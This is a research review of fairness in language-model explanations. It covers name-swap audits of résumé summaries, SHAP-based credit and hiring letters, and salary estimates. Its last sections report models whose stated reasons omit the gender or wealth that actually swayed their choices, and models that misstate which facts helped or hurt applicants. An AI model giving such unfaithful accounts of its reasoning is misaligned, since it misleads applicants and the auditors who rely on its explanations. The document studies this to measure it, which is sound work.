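The largest gap between any two groups' average summary lengths was 0.71 tokens, in summaries that averaged 85 to 119 tokens depending on the model. The largest gap in sentiment was 0.01 on a scale from -1 to +1. The length gaps were too small for a reader to notice. They were statistically significant in all four models, but with so many summaries, even a difference of a fraction of a word can be.

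The factual sentences were also broadly stable. A classifier sorted them by the kind of work they described, such as managerial or analytical, and changing the name moved each category's share by less than two percentage points. A second program estimated the probability that the résumé supported each sentence. GPT-4o-mini was less stable on this measure. For its third sentence, the highest and lowest estimates among the eight names differed by 0.30 on average. There are no repeated runs with the same name to compare this figure with, and a low estimate rarely meant a false statement. When one of the researchers checked 50 low-scoring sentences, 40 were fair paraphrases and only 3 contained invented facts.

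### Looking for extreme changes

Large changes in opposite directions can average out to near zero, so Nghiem and colleagues looked at how often the fourth sentence changed a great deal. They measured agency with a classifier that scores, from 0 to 1, how far the wording presents someone as active and decisive. They measured subjectivity with a dictionary-based score.

They first compared the two runs for each name and set a threshold that only 5 percent of the gaps between runs exceeded. For agency in Gemma's summaries, this threshold was 0.169. They then held the seed fixed, changed the name, and counted how often the gap exceeded the threshold. When the name changed from an Asian man's to a White woman's, this happened almost 10 percent of the time, or 1.93 times as often as in the repeat runs. A ratio of 1 would mean that changing the name produced large gaps no more often than running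 the prompt again.

The table gives the agency results for the pair of groups with the highest ratio in each model.

| Model | Average gap, same name | Average gap, different names | Ratio of large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.025 | 0.048 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.036 | 0.063 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.054 | 0.077 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.079 | 0.081 | 1.06 |

GPT-4o-mini's wording changed more than Gemma's when the name changed, but it changed almost as much when the name stayed the same, so its ratio is close to 1.

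The large gaps occurred in both directions. In the Gemma comparison of Asian men with White women, 4.6 percent of pairs had a large gap in one direction and 5.0 percent in the other. The average signed difference was only 0.001.

A large gap in the score may also reflect a small difference in meaning. In one pair about a chief executive's job, Llama referred to "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The full sentences scored 0.08 and 0.90 for agency, though directing staff sounds at least as active as staff management. The subjectivity score is even cruder because a single word such as "key" can move it from 0 to 1.

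### Is it the name or just a different prompt?

This study's baseline is easy to exceed for the three open models. At temperature 0, the seed has no random draw to control, so the two runs could differ only through small numerical effects. About 77 percent of Gemma's repeat runs got exactly the same agency score. Almost any edit to the prompt might produce more variation than that, including swapping one White man's name for another.

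Inserting an irrelevant word as a placebo can test whether adding any word to a prompt would shift the results. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" at the same place in a prompt. Across five models, "Black" shifted the average result by 0.102 and "White" by 0.025, compared with -0.008 for "standing". In that test, the shifts were not explained simply by the addition of a word.

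Nghiem and colleagues have no equivalent control, but two of their findings suggest that the social meaning of the names matters. Differences in name length did not predict large gaps, and large gaps were more common between names of different races than between names of the same race. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, had also found meaningful differences in résumé summaries more often when they varied race than when they varied gender.

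However, all the names within a racial group shared a surname, such as Washington for Black applicants and Yang for Asian applicants. A swap within a race therefore changed only the first name, while a swap between races also changed the surname. This larger edit could explain some or all of the difference. Comparing names from the same group that differ in both first name and surname would help show whether it does.

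### Do the changes affect hiring scores?

Nghiem and colleagues then asked two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, to act as hiring managers and rate applicants from 1 to 10. Depending on the condition, the models saw the original résumé, only the evaluative sentence, or the full four-sentence summary. Each condition covered 5,000 sets of eight applicants whose résumés differed only in name.

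The judges showed a small directional bias when given the résumé. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Black and Hispanic women had the highest average score for overall fit, 5.66, and White men the lowest, 5.50. When it was given only Gemma's evaluative sentences, the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from about 0.17 points to 0.04. Several of the remaining differences were statistically significant, but all were tiny. One likely reason is that the name appeared on the résumé but not in the summary.

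However, scores for the same candidate varied more. For Gemma's summaries, the table shows how often the highest and lowest fit scores in a set of eight differed by at least two points.

| Judge | Résumé | Evaluative sentence only | Full summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.4% | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemma | 8.1% | 20.6% | 8.3% |

Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability. An applicant's score depends on which version of the text the judge reads, but no group does better overall, so an audit of group averages would miss it.

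These percentages don't show that names caused the instability. In the résumé condition, the judge read the same document eight times with a different name each time. In the evaluative-sentence condition, it read eight separately generated texts, which would vary somewhat even under one name. The right comparison would be eight summaries written under a single name, but the study did not score such sets.

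GPT-4o-mini's own summaries suggest what that comparison might show. Changing the name had almost no effect on their wording beyond ordinary variation, yet when GPT-4o-mini judged the evaluative sentence alone, 13.7 percent of its sets had a gap of two or more points, close to the 14.0 percent for Gemma's summaries. Much of the instability therefore probably comes from scoring different texts, regardless of the names.

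The wording still matters when the judge reads the full summary. Among the tenth of Gemma's sets in which agency varied most, 15.2 percent had a gap of at least two points, compared with 5.1 percent of the rest. The judges were language models scoring other models' text, and no human recruiters took part. A recruiter might ignore a phrase that moves a model's score by two points, or react to differences that don't affect the models' scores.

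### The same cases are fragile without a name change

Nghiem and colleagues also checked whether the sets with large gaps between names were unstable even when the name stayed the same. They marked a set as fragile if at least one of its eight names produced a large gap between that name's two runs. About 20 percent of all sets were fragile. Among sets with a large gap between two names, 72 to 88 percent were fragile, depending on the model and the measure.

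A plausible explanation is that some prompts lead to many close choices between words. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1. If "leads" and "supports" are about equally likely, a new name or a busier server could change which word the model generates.

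It would be a mistake to attribute the other 12 to 28 percent to names, because a set of eight names allows 28 comparisons between names but only 8 between repeat runs, which gives more chances to find a large gap between names. The 28 percent figure also comes from GPT-4o-mini, the model with almost no excess variation between names. More repeat runs would probably show that some of the apparently stable sets were fragile too. Given the overlap, repeated runs could also serve as a screening tool.

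### Is instability unfair if it favours no group?

Nghiem and colleagues argue that it is. They appeal to counterfactual fairness, the principle that a person's outcome should stay the same if their protected attribute alone were different. They also argue that arbitrary treatment is harmful even when no group loses on average.

A model whose outputs vary randomly will fail a strict version of the principle even if it is blind to names, which is the difficulty with the first argument. *Position* (2026) notes that this variability breaks counterfactual consistency and recommends controlling the random seed. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) instead compares collections of outputs for each group, so that one unusual text does not decide the result. By this approach, a model is unfair if the name changes which explanations a person is likely to get. If the name makes no difference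 beyond ordinary variation, the problem is general unreliability.

This distinction may not comfort an applicant who receives one poor summary and can't ask for the other seven. But arbitrariness is a different complaint from discrimination, and philosophers disagree about when it wrongs anyone. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, which Nghiem and colleagues cite, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrary decisions are a moral concern only in special circumstances. Their main worry is that widespread use of the same algorithm could arbitrarily exclude a person from many opportunities.

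*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would predict. Random variation between runs would not by itself produce this pattern, because each application gets a new draw. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) suggests that some arbitrariness in hiring may be necessary to stop every employer from rejecting the same people, though it considers arbitrariness less acceptable in law and medicine. In the résumé study, however, résumés with more past jobs tended to have more extreme changes, so some applicants might face unstable summaries wherever they applied.

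Even if the differences between generated texts favor no group on average, the model could still be discriminating. It might consistently describe women as less capable when they apply to be mechanics and more capable when they apply to be nurses. These effects could cancel out in the average, even though the model treats applicants differently because of their sex in both jobs. To detect this, researchers would need to run each résumé many times under each name, because two runs are too few to distinguish a consistent effect on one résumé from chance.

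In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite consumer complaints in styles associated with different ages, levels of education and social classes, and then asked three AI systems to choose a remedy. The share of complaints that received money differed by no more than half a percentage point between groups. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time. In the system that Priest analysed in most detail, consistent effects of the writer's apparent background explained about 1.6 percent of the variation between versions. Priest recommends that audits separately report differences between groups and instability in individual cases.

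All four models in the résumé study date from 2024, and two have fewer than ten billion parameters, so newer systems may behave differently. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, including several released in 2026, and measured variation between repeated runs. None of their 1,386 comparisons of pain ratings and opioid decisions remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Each model also wrote a short rationale for its answer, but Young and Matthews did not analyse the rationales.

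## At which step does a difference enter the explanation?

A difference between groups can enter an explanation before a language model writes any of it. When a conventional model predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, separate software identifies which facts drove the prediction, and a language model can then turn the result into a letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models* (Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues) both study this arrangement. Researchers have found gaps between groups at both steps, identifying the facts and writing the letter.

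Write *s* for the technical explanation that the first step produces. The explanation factor then expands to

p(e | d, x, a) = Σ p(s | d, x, a) × p(e | s, d, x, a)

where the sum covers every possible *s*. The first term describes the technical explanation, and the second describes its translation into prose. An auditor who compares only the finished letters can't tell which term produced a gap.

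### One applicant's SHAP values

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) follows one applicant through both steps. The applicant, taken from a dataset of 1,000 German loan applications from the 1970s, wanted to borrow 5,096 Deutschmarks over 48 months. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, estimated a 70 percent probability that the applicant was a bad credit risk. The threshold for refusal was 25 percent, so the decision was to refuse the loan.

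SHAP takes the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the facts in that person's file. In an invented example, a model uses only the length of the loan and the applicant's account balance, and its average prediction is a 30 percent risk. Including the long loan alone raises the prediction to 50 percent, including the low balance alone raises it to 40 percent, and including both raises it to 70 percent.

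The loan's length therefore adds 20 points if it comes first in the calculation (from 30 to 50) and 30 points if it comes second (from 40 to 70). Its SHAP value is the average, 25 points. The balance adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, for an average of 15. The two values add up to 40 points, the difference between 30 and 70 percent. With more facts, SHAP averages over every possible order. Here a positive value counts towards refusal and a negative value towards approval.

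For the real applicant, loan length had the largest SHAP value, followed by the low account balance. Both counted against the application. The third largest was for a credit history categorized as "critical", which slightly lowered the predicted risk despite its name. More than 40 percent of approved borrowers were in the same category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these values into a letter that reported all three facts and their effects correctly.

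### Gaps in the technical explanation

Fidelity is how closely a technical explanation matches the model it explains. Many methods fit a simple model, E, that people can read and that imitates a complex model, B. A common measure of fidelity for a group *g* is the share of its members for whom the two models agree:

fidelity(g) = number of people in g with E(x) = B(x) / number of people in g

If the explanatory model gives the same output as the complex model for 95 percent of men and 85 percent of women, the fidelity gap is 10 percentage points. Explanations of decisions about women would be wrong more often, even if the complex model treated both sexes alike.

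*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured these gaps on four datasets, using models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, passed the bar exam, died in intensive care or reoffended. It found gaps of up to 7 percent between subgroups, and fidelity up to 21 percent lower for disadvantaged groups than on average. According to Zewe's MIT news article *In bias we trust?* (2022), the 7 percent gap was between racial groups in the law-school data. The 21 percent figure comes from the same dataset, for LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one person's case.

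The detailed results include a larger gap in the income data, where LIME matched a neural network's predictions 20.6 percentage points less often for one sex than for the other. Fidelity for the lower-scoring sex was 6.9 points below the overall average, which implies that this group made up about two-thirds of the data (1 − 6.9/20.6 = 0.67). In this dataset, the larger group is men. Balagopalan and colleagues also note that the smaller group does not always get the worse explanations.

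SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every feature, because its values add up exactly to the prediction. Gaps appeared when the researchers used fewer features. This matters for letters, which can mention only a few features. The letter to the German applicant used only the three largest SHAP values.

A fidelity gap can also hide or exaggerate discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

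gap between groups in E's decisions = gap in B's decisions + gap in average error

where the error is E's answer minus B's. Suppose that a model approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. If the explanation model approves 5 points too few in A and 5 points too many in B, it shows approval rates of 55 and 45 percent. Someone who relied on the explanations would think that the gap was 10 points rather than 20.

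Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, looked for gaps in four properties, using three datasets and six explanation methods:

- **Fidelity.** One of their two measures slightly changes the facts that the explanation treats as unimportant. If the prediction changes a lot, fidelity is low.
- **Stability.** The explanation should change little when all the facts change slightly.
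- **Consistency.** The explanation should change little when the method runs again on the same facts. This is the same idea as a repeat-run baseline.
- **Sparsity.** An explanation is sparser if it gives weight to fewer facts, which makes it easier to read.

Dai and colleagues found significant gaps in 18.5 percent of 162 comparisons, mostly in fidelity and sparsity. That is well above the 5 percent expected by chance, but the individual results are weak. Each comparison uses five averages per group, from five random splits of the same dataset. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008, so none of the results would remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 162 comparisons. They also point out that a gap in sparsity isn't necessarily a fault. If the model uses more facts for one group, an accurate explanation for that group should be more complex.

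Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended this work to text. They used five small language models, the largest with 355 million parameters, and six methods that score the importance of each word. The models classified text and did not write explanations. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4 percent showed a significant difference between male and female texts. In 54.8 percent, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations.

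The gaps persisted in two models that the researchers trained from scratch on pairs of sentences differing only in gendered words. Biased training data therefore can't be the only cause. But the models' task was to identify the gender, so they had to rely on the words that differed. A classifier might learn to look for female words and treat everything else as male. Its explanations would then differ by gender even without any stereotype. Gaps were less common in tasks where gender mattered less.

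The data can also create gaps at this step. In simulations reported in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), LIME's fidelity gaps grew when the training data lacked part of the disadvantaged group's range, when the facts predicted the outcome differently in each group, or when the model lacked an important variable. The effects were larger for neural networks than for linear models.

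### Testing the translation into prose

Van den Bulck and colleagues assume the SHAP values are correct and test only the second step. They trained a random forest on each of four datasets, leaving out the protected attributes, and selected 100 people per dataset who would receive an unfavourable decision. The thresholds in the table are the predicted probabilities of a bad outcome that triggered this decision.

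| People in the dataset | Unfavourable decision | Threshold | Test cases at or above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | Loan refused | 25% | 134 of 200 |
| Saudi private-sector employees | Promotion denied | 40% | 125 of 235 |
| Portuguese secondary-school students | Remedial classes | 10% | 100 of 130 |
| US law students | Law-school admission refused | 50% | 585 of 4,086 |

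The last three decisions are hypothetical. The models actually predicted whether employees would leave, whether students would fail their final year and whether law students would fail the bar exam. The researchers set the thresholds to produce enough unfavourable cases, which helps explain why more than three-quarters of the Portuguese students in the test data would have to take remedial classes.

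Five language models then wrote an explanation of up to 250 words for each person. The prompt contained the person's file, the three largest SHAP values, the predicted probability, the threshold, and a statement that the prediction had not used protected attributes. One version of the file included the person's true protected attributes, another omitted them, and a third changed one of them, for example from "female" to "male".

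The researchers measured the faithfulness, coverage and tone of each explanation. Faithfulness meant correctly giving the values, ranking the three main facts and identifying whether each one helped or hurt. Coverage meant which other facts were mentioned. Tone was the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the total of the two, so it ran from -1 to +1.

A sixth language model extracted the claims from each explanation. The researchers checked its output for 100 explanations and found 94 fully correct. They also checked every significant result for extraction errors. The tests here take into account the direction of each difference, unlike the main tests in Veldanda's study.

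### Five comparisons and one worked case

The three versions of the prompt allow five comparisons. The table applies them to the tone of GPT-4.1's explanations to the Portuguese students.

| Comparison | What it compares | Result for girls and boys |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Two groups, with the attribute disclosed | Girls 0.44, boys 0.37 (p = 0.011) |
| Indirect | Two groups, with the attribute withheld | No significant gap (p = 0.34) |
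| Disclosure | The same people, with the attribute disclosed and withheld | No significant change for either sex |
| Direct | The same people, with the true and the swapped attribute | Girls 0.44, the same girls labelled as boys 0.36 (p = 0.002) |
| Value | People from different groups, all shown with the same attribute | Girls labelled as boys and actual boys about the same (p = 0.74) |

In the total comparison, boys received less positive explanations than girls. Differences in their school records do not appear to explain this, because there was no significant gap in the indirect comparison, where the model received the same records without the students' sex. In the direct comparison, changing only the label on the girls' records from "female" to "male" made their explanations no more positive than the boys'. The value comparison confirms the label's effect, since girls' and boys' records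 produced equally positive explanations when both were labeled "male".

The disclosure comparison is less informative here because revealing a student's sex might slightly raise the tone for girls and slightly lower it for boys, with each change too small to detect. Relabelling boys as girls also produced no significant change in tone, although the sample had only 40 boys, compared with 60 girls.

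The direct comparison is a form of name-swap test and comes closest of the five to testing explanation fairness. The total and indirect comparisons involve different people with different files, so a gap can reflect real differences between those people.

The change in tone is small. In an explanation with 25 positive or negative words, replacing one positive word with a negative one would account for it: 18 positive and 7 negative words give a score of 0.44, while 17 and 8 give 0.36. The word list comes from research on product reviews, and the researchers did not ask students whether they noticed a difference.

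Across all the datasets and models, Van den Bulck and colleagues report 59 significant gaps: 19 in faithfulness, 34 in coverage and 6 in tone. Some of the measures overlap, so these are not 59 separate effects. For example, an explanation that says race and gender played no part in the decision counts as mentioning race, mentioning gender and mentioning more protected attributes overall.

Some of the 59 are also probably false positives. The researchers corrected for multiple tests only within small batches, such as the tests for one dataset, model and attribute. There are several hundred batches, each with up to a 5 percent chance of producing a false positive if there are no real differences. Results that several comparisons support, such as the one for GPT-4.1, are more convincing than isolated ones.

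### False reasons that fall more often on one group

Explanations can become unequal when a model tends to misreport certain facts and those facts are more common in one group. That group then receives more false explanations, even if the model does not use group membership.

The clearest example comes from the Saudi employees. One to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour in the SHAP values, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". This much experience was more common among women (53 percent) than men (26 percent). The model correctly stated whether the most important fact counted for or against the employee for 36.5 percent of women and 70.2 percent of men.

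A rough calculation shows how the error produces the gap:

gap in error rates ≈ (share of women with the fact − share of men with it) × error rate for that fact

This gives (0.53 − 0.26) × 37/39, or about 26 percentage points, assuming that experience was the most important fact in these cases. The observed gap was 34 points, so this one error could account for most of it.

The same error affected younger employees, who also had less experience. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct direction for 34 percent of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67 percent of older ones. Labelling the younger employees as older only changed their figure from 34 to 32 percent. The facts in their files caused the errors, so withholding the protected attribute would not prevent these errors.

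People with the same experience face the same risk of a false reason, but more women than men would receive a misleading letter. A woman who believed it might wait to gain more experience before applying again, even though the decision model had counted her current level of experience in her favour.

A second kind of error arises when the file contains no obvious reason for the decision. In a third of the student cases, all three of the largest SHAP values pointed towards passing. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B sometimes described these favourable facts as risks. Explanations for students who had never failed a class included the phrase "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The low threshold probably made cases with no obvious reason common. An accurate explanation could have said that even a small risk of failing was enough to require remedial classes.

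Students in poor health were in this position more often than those in good health (44 percent compared with 25 percent). With the protected attributes withheld, Ministral was correct about whether the main facts helped or hurt in 56 percent of cases for students in poor health and 75 percent for those in good health. For Mistral Large, the figures were 83 and 92 percent.

GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed the facts, telling Saudi employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few. This happened in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt disclosed the protected attributes and in 20 of 38 when it withheld them. It is unclear why withholding them would have this effect.

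These errors were much rarer in the two most expensive models, which had no significant gaps in faithfulness. The table gives accuracy across all four datasets with the attributes disclosed. "Direction" means correctly saying whether a fact helped or hurt.

| Model | Values | Direction | Ranking | Significant gaps in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 0 |
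| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 3 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 11 |

The choice of model could have changed the German applicant's letter. GPT-4o-mini never correctly described three facts that sound bad but are favourable, including a "critical" credit history. Claude and GPT-4.1 described them correctly 80 to 94 percent of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, the letter would probably have listed the credit history as a reason for the refusal.

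### When the model sees the protected attribute

Disclosing a protected attribute can change an explanation even when nothing else in the file changes. In the student data, GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 28 percent of explanations for students in poor health and 2 percent for those in good health. When the researchers changed the label from good to bad, mentions rose from 2 to 44 percent. Nearly half of the mentions for students in poor health were false claims that health affected the outcome, even though the researchers had stated in the prompt that the prediction did not use it.

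Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most faithful model overall but accounted for half of the 34 gaps in coverage. For 38 percent of non-white law-school applicants and 12 percent of white applicants, its explanation added that gender and race had played no role in the decision. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their rate to 10 percent.

The disclaimer was true, but it took up space in the explanation. Law-school explanations with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7 percent of the facts outside the top three, compared with 23.6 percent for those without one. For non-white applicants, disclosing the attributes cut the share of these facts mentioned from 28.0 to 14.7 percent. Each file contained only three such facts, so the average fell from 0.84 to 0.44 facts per explanation, equivalent to one fewer fact for about four in ten applicants.

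It is less certain that explanations for white applicants mentioned more of these facts. The published averages imply that they mentioned about 26 percent of them, but the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant. Relabelling non-white applicants as white did not significantly increase the number of additional facts either. Race clearly affected how often the disclaimer appeared, but a larger test is needed to determine whether it affected the rest of the explanation.

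Stating the attribute in the prompt also changed the tone for groups other than boys. GPT-4o-mini's average tone for German loan applicants aged 30 or over fell from 0.04 to -0.03 when the prompt gave their age as 25. Mistral Large's average for students under 17 fell from 0.42 to 0.29 when the prompt disclosed the protected attributes. Van den Bulck and colleagues see a pattern in which the tone becomes more negative when the prompt places someone in a group that people associate with worse outcomes.

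The facts in a file can also affect coverage and tone. Models mentioned law applicants' university grades more often when the grades were above average, and more women had such grades. Explanations for women therefore mentioned grades more often, and labelling men as women did not raise the rate for men to the women's level. Ministral wrote more negatively about women's loan applications even when the applications were labelled as male (0.03 compared with 0.12 for actual men). More of the women had negative account balances, which may explain part of this gap, but most of it remains unexplained.

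The study used one English prompt template and generated one explanation per prompt. Some groups were too small for useful comparisons. Only 2 of the 100 applicants in the German data were not foreign workers, and only 14 of the Saudi employees had health problems. Two of the language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the German data are about 50 years old. The gaps may therefore differ in size for current models and real applicants, but the experiment shows that both routes can occur.

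### Causes in training

The swap experiments show that a label can change an explanation, but not how the model came to respond to it. The researchers suggest that language models absorb stereotypes from their training data, which would fit the pattern in tone. They did not test this by changing the training data.

There is better evidence that models replace surprising information with something more plausible. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave four language models SHAP values with the signs reversed, so that scoring goals might appear to reduce a football team's chance of an award. In 15 to 31 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation gave the original direction instead of the one in the prompt. The researchers expected ordinary mistakes to cause this in only about 4 percent of cases.

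In the student data, the models most often restored the original direction for past failures, which are hard to present as an advantage. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues hypothesize that the models' own knowledge overrides an implausible prompt. This would explain why GPT-4o-mini treated limited experience as a disadvantage, but it would not by itself explain why a model writes more negatively about a student labelled as a boy.

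Preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models rate highly, could also play a part. If raters reward reassurance about discrimination, a model might learn to add disclaimers when an applicant is described as not white. But the prompt had already said that the prediction did not use protected attributes, so Claude may have learned only when to repeat that statement. Alternatively, it may have picked up the association between race and disclaimers from ordinary text. Running the same swaps on a model before and after preference training would help separate these explanations.

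## Can explanations look equal while decisions are unequal?

Veldanda and Van den Bulck and colleagues held the decision constant and looked for differences in the explanation. In the reverse case, the decisions are unfair but the explanations are equally good. Experiments on hiring, lending and sentencing have come close to showing this in language models, but most checked only whether the explanation mentioned the protected attribute, not whether it was equally good for everyone.

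### Lower salaries in similar words

Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one male and one female for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions kept the same skills, education and employment record but differed in the name, title and pronouns at the top, in a clause about affiliations and languages, and in some descriptive wording. One example pairs Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", with Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

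Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read every version in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior human-resources expert with fairness training. In each role, each model received five separate requests about each version: three for a salary estimate (asked in slightly different ways), one for a list of suitable jobs, and one for a short hiring rationale. The planned total was therefore 2,484 × 12 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 1,490,400 requests.

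When the prompt told the models to consider the entire profile, all five gave the male versions a higher average salary in both roles. The gap ranged from 0.98 to 2.82 percent of the average for the female versions, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The gaps are signed averages over nearly 2,500 résumés, so the ordinary variation that Nghiem and colleagues measured should largely cancel out.

The tone of the rationales did not reveal this. In nine of the ten combinations of model and role, rationales for the female versions were slightly more positive, by less than 0.01 on a scale from -1 to +1. They also contained a larger share of warm adjectives and a smaller share of agency adjectives, which present someone as assertive. These differences were at most about two adjectives per hundred.

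### Separating the name from the wording

The salary gap in the main experiment is not purely a response to gender, because some wording in the male versions, such as "senior manager", could be a legitimate reason to estimate a higher salary. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 300 of the résumés, varying the identity header (name, title and pronouns) separately from the gendered descriptions.

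Each résumé now had four versions. With invented salaries, the results for one résumé might look like this:

| | Female-coded description | Male-coded description |
|---|---|---|
| Female header | $80,000 | $80,900 |
| Male header | $81,000 | $82,100 |

Changing only the header adds $1,000 with the female-coded description and $1,200 with the male-coded one, an average of $1,100. Changing only the description adds $900 with the female header and $1,100 with the male one, an average of $1,000. The two averages add up to $2,100, the full difference between the original female and male versions.

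GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so the experiment used the other four models. The table shows the effect of replacing a female header with a male one while keeping the description the same. Salary effects are in percent, and the other two columns show changes in the share of adjectives in percentage points. An asterisk marks a result that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

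| Role and model | Salary | Warm adjectives | Agency adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, GPT-4o-mini | -0.41 | +0.64 | -0.83 |
| Recruiter, DeepSeek | +1.47* | +0.04 | -0.36 |
| Recruiter, Llama | +1.33* | -0.35 | -0.12 |
| Recruiter, Mistral | +1.19* | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Senior expert, GPT-4o-mini | -0.19 | +0.58 | -0.90* |
| Senior expert, DeepSeek | +0.45 | +0.01 | -0.13 |
| Senior expert, Llama | +1.99* | +0.56 | -0.36 |
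| Senior expert, Mistral | +0.47 | -0.01 | +0.14 |

As recruiters, three of the four models estimated a higher salary under the male header. Only one of the 16 effects on the rationales was detectable. GPT-4o-mini used fewer agency adjectives under the male header, contrary to the stereotype, and in that case the header had no significant effect on the estimated salary. In the four cases where the male header raised the estimated salary, the measured wording did not detectably change.

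The descriptions had a much stronger influence on the rationales. When Mistral acted as a recruiter, switching from female-coded to male-coded descriptions reduced the share of warm adjectives by 5.29 points and raised the share of agency adjectives by 3.77 points. Much of this change came from Mistral repeating adjectives from the descriptions. After Keita and colleagues removed the adjectives that appeared in only one set of descriptions, the changes shrank to 2.06 and 0.72 points. For GPT-4o-mini in the same role, the reduction in warm adjectives shrank from 3.59 points to a non-significant 0.48.

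The null results for the header are fairly precise, but the experiment could have missed a difference of one adjective in 200, because the 95 percent confidence intervals extend about 0.4 to 0.9 points on either side of each estimate. Adjective counts also can't show whether one rationale gave more specific reasons than another.

A more important limitation is that the model wrote each rationale in a separate request, without seeing its own salary estimate or being asked to justify a salary. Keita and colleagues caution that the rationale therefore does not explain the salary. The model might have written something different if asked to defend the lower figure. The experiment shows that a model can give different salary estimates for two versions of a candidate while writing rationales that are alike on these measures.

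### Reasons that leave out the protected attribute

In other experiments, the model gives its decision and reasons together. This removes the problem of separate requests but makes the explanations harder to compare, because an acceptance and a refusal need different reasons. Researchers have mostly asked the simpler question of whether the reasons mention the attribute that changed the decision.

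Luo, Nahian and colleagues (*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, 2026) call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. According to Matton, Ness and colleagues (*Walk the Talk?*, 2025), Turpin and colleagues (2023) were among the first to document these flaws in language models, using ambiguous questions that invited stereotyped answers.

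Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man described as intelligent and compassionate and a 26-year-old woman described as helpful and good at solving problems. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74 percent of the time. The researchers then swapped the genders and left everything else the same. The model now chose the younger candidate, who had become a man, 30 percent of the time. If gender had played no part, that figure should have stayed at about 74 percent.

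None of the explanations cited gender. In one, the younger woman was better qualified because of her problem-solving skills. In another, written after the swap, the older woman had an advantage because of her age and experience. Each reason is plausible on its own, and a reader can see the inconsistency only by comparing the two versions.

To measure such gaps between influence and explanation, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each fact in a question. The causal effect is how much the model's answers change when the fact changes. The explanation-implied effect is how often the explanations present the fact as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the facts:

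faithfulness = correlation(causal effects, explanation-implied effects)

One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which of them was generally incompetent. GPT-4o's results were as follows:

| Fact | Causal effect | Explanation-implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
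| Whether each man was rich or poor | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no influence, and never cited their wealth, which had the most. The simple correlation is -0.5. Matton and colleagues report -0.34 (90 percent interval from -0.92 to 0.28) because their statistical model also draws on the other questions.

An influence that a model's explanation omits may be caution rather than prejudice. GPT-4o almost always answered that the question was too ambiguous to settle. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was no less ambiguous, but the model often chose the man asking for help. It had apparently been avoiding a judgement about a poor person, which its explanation did not mention.

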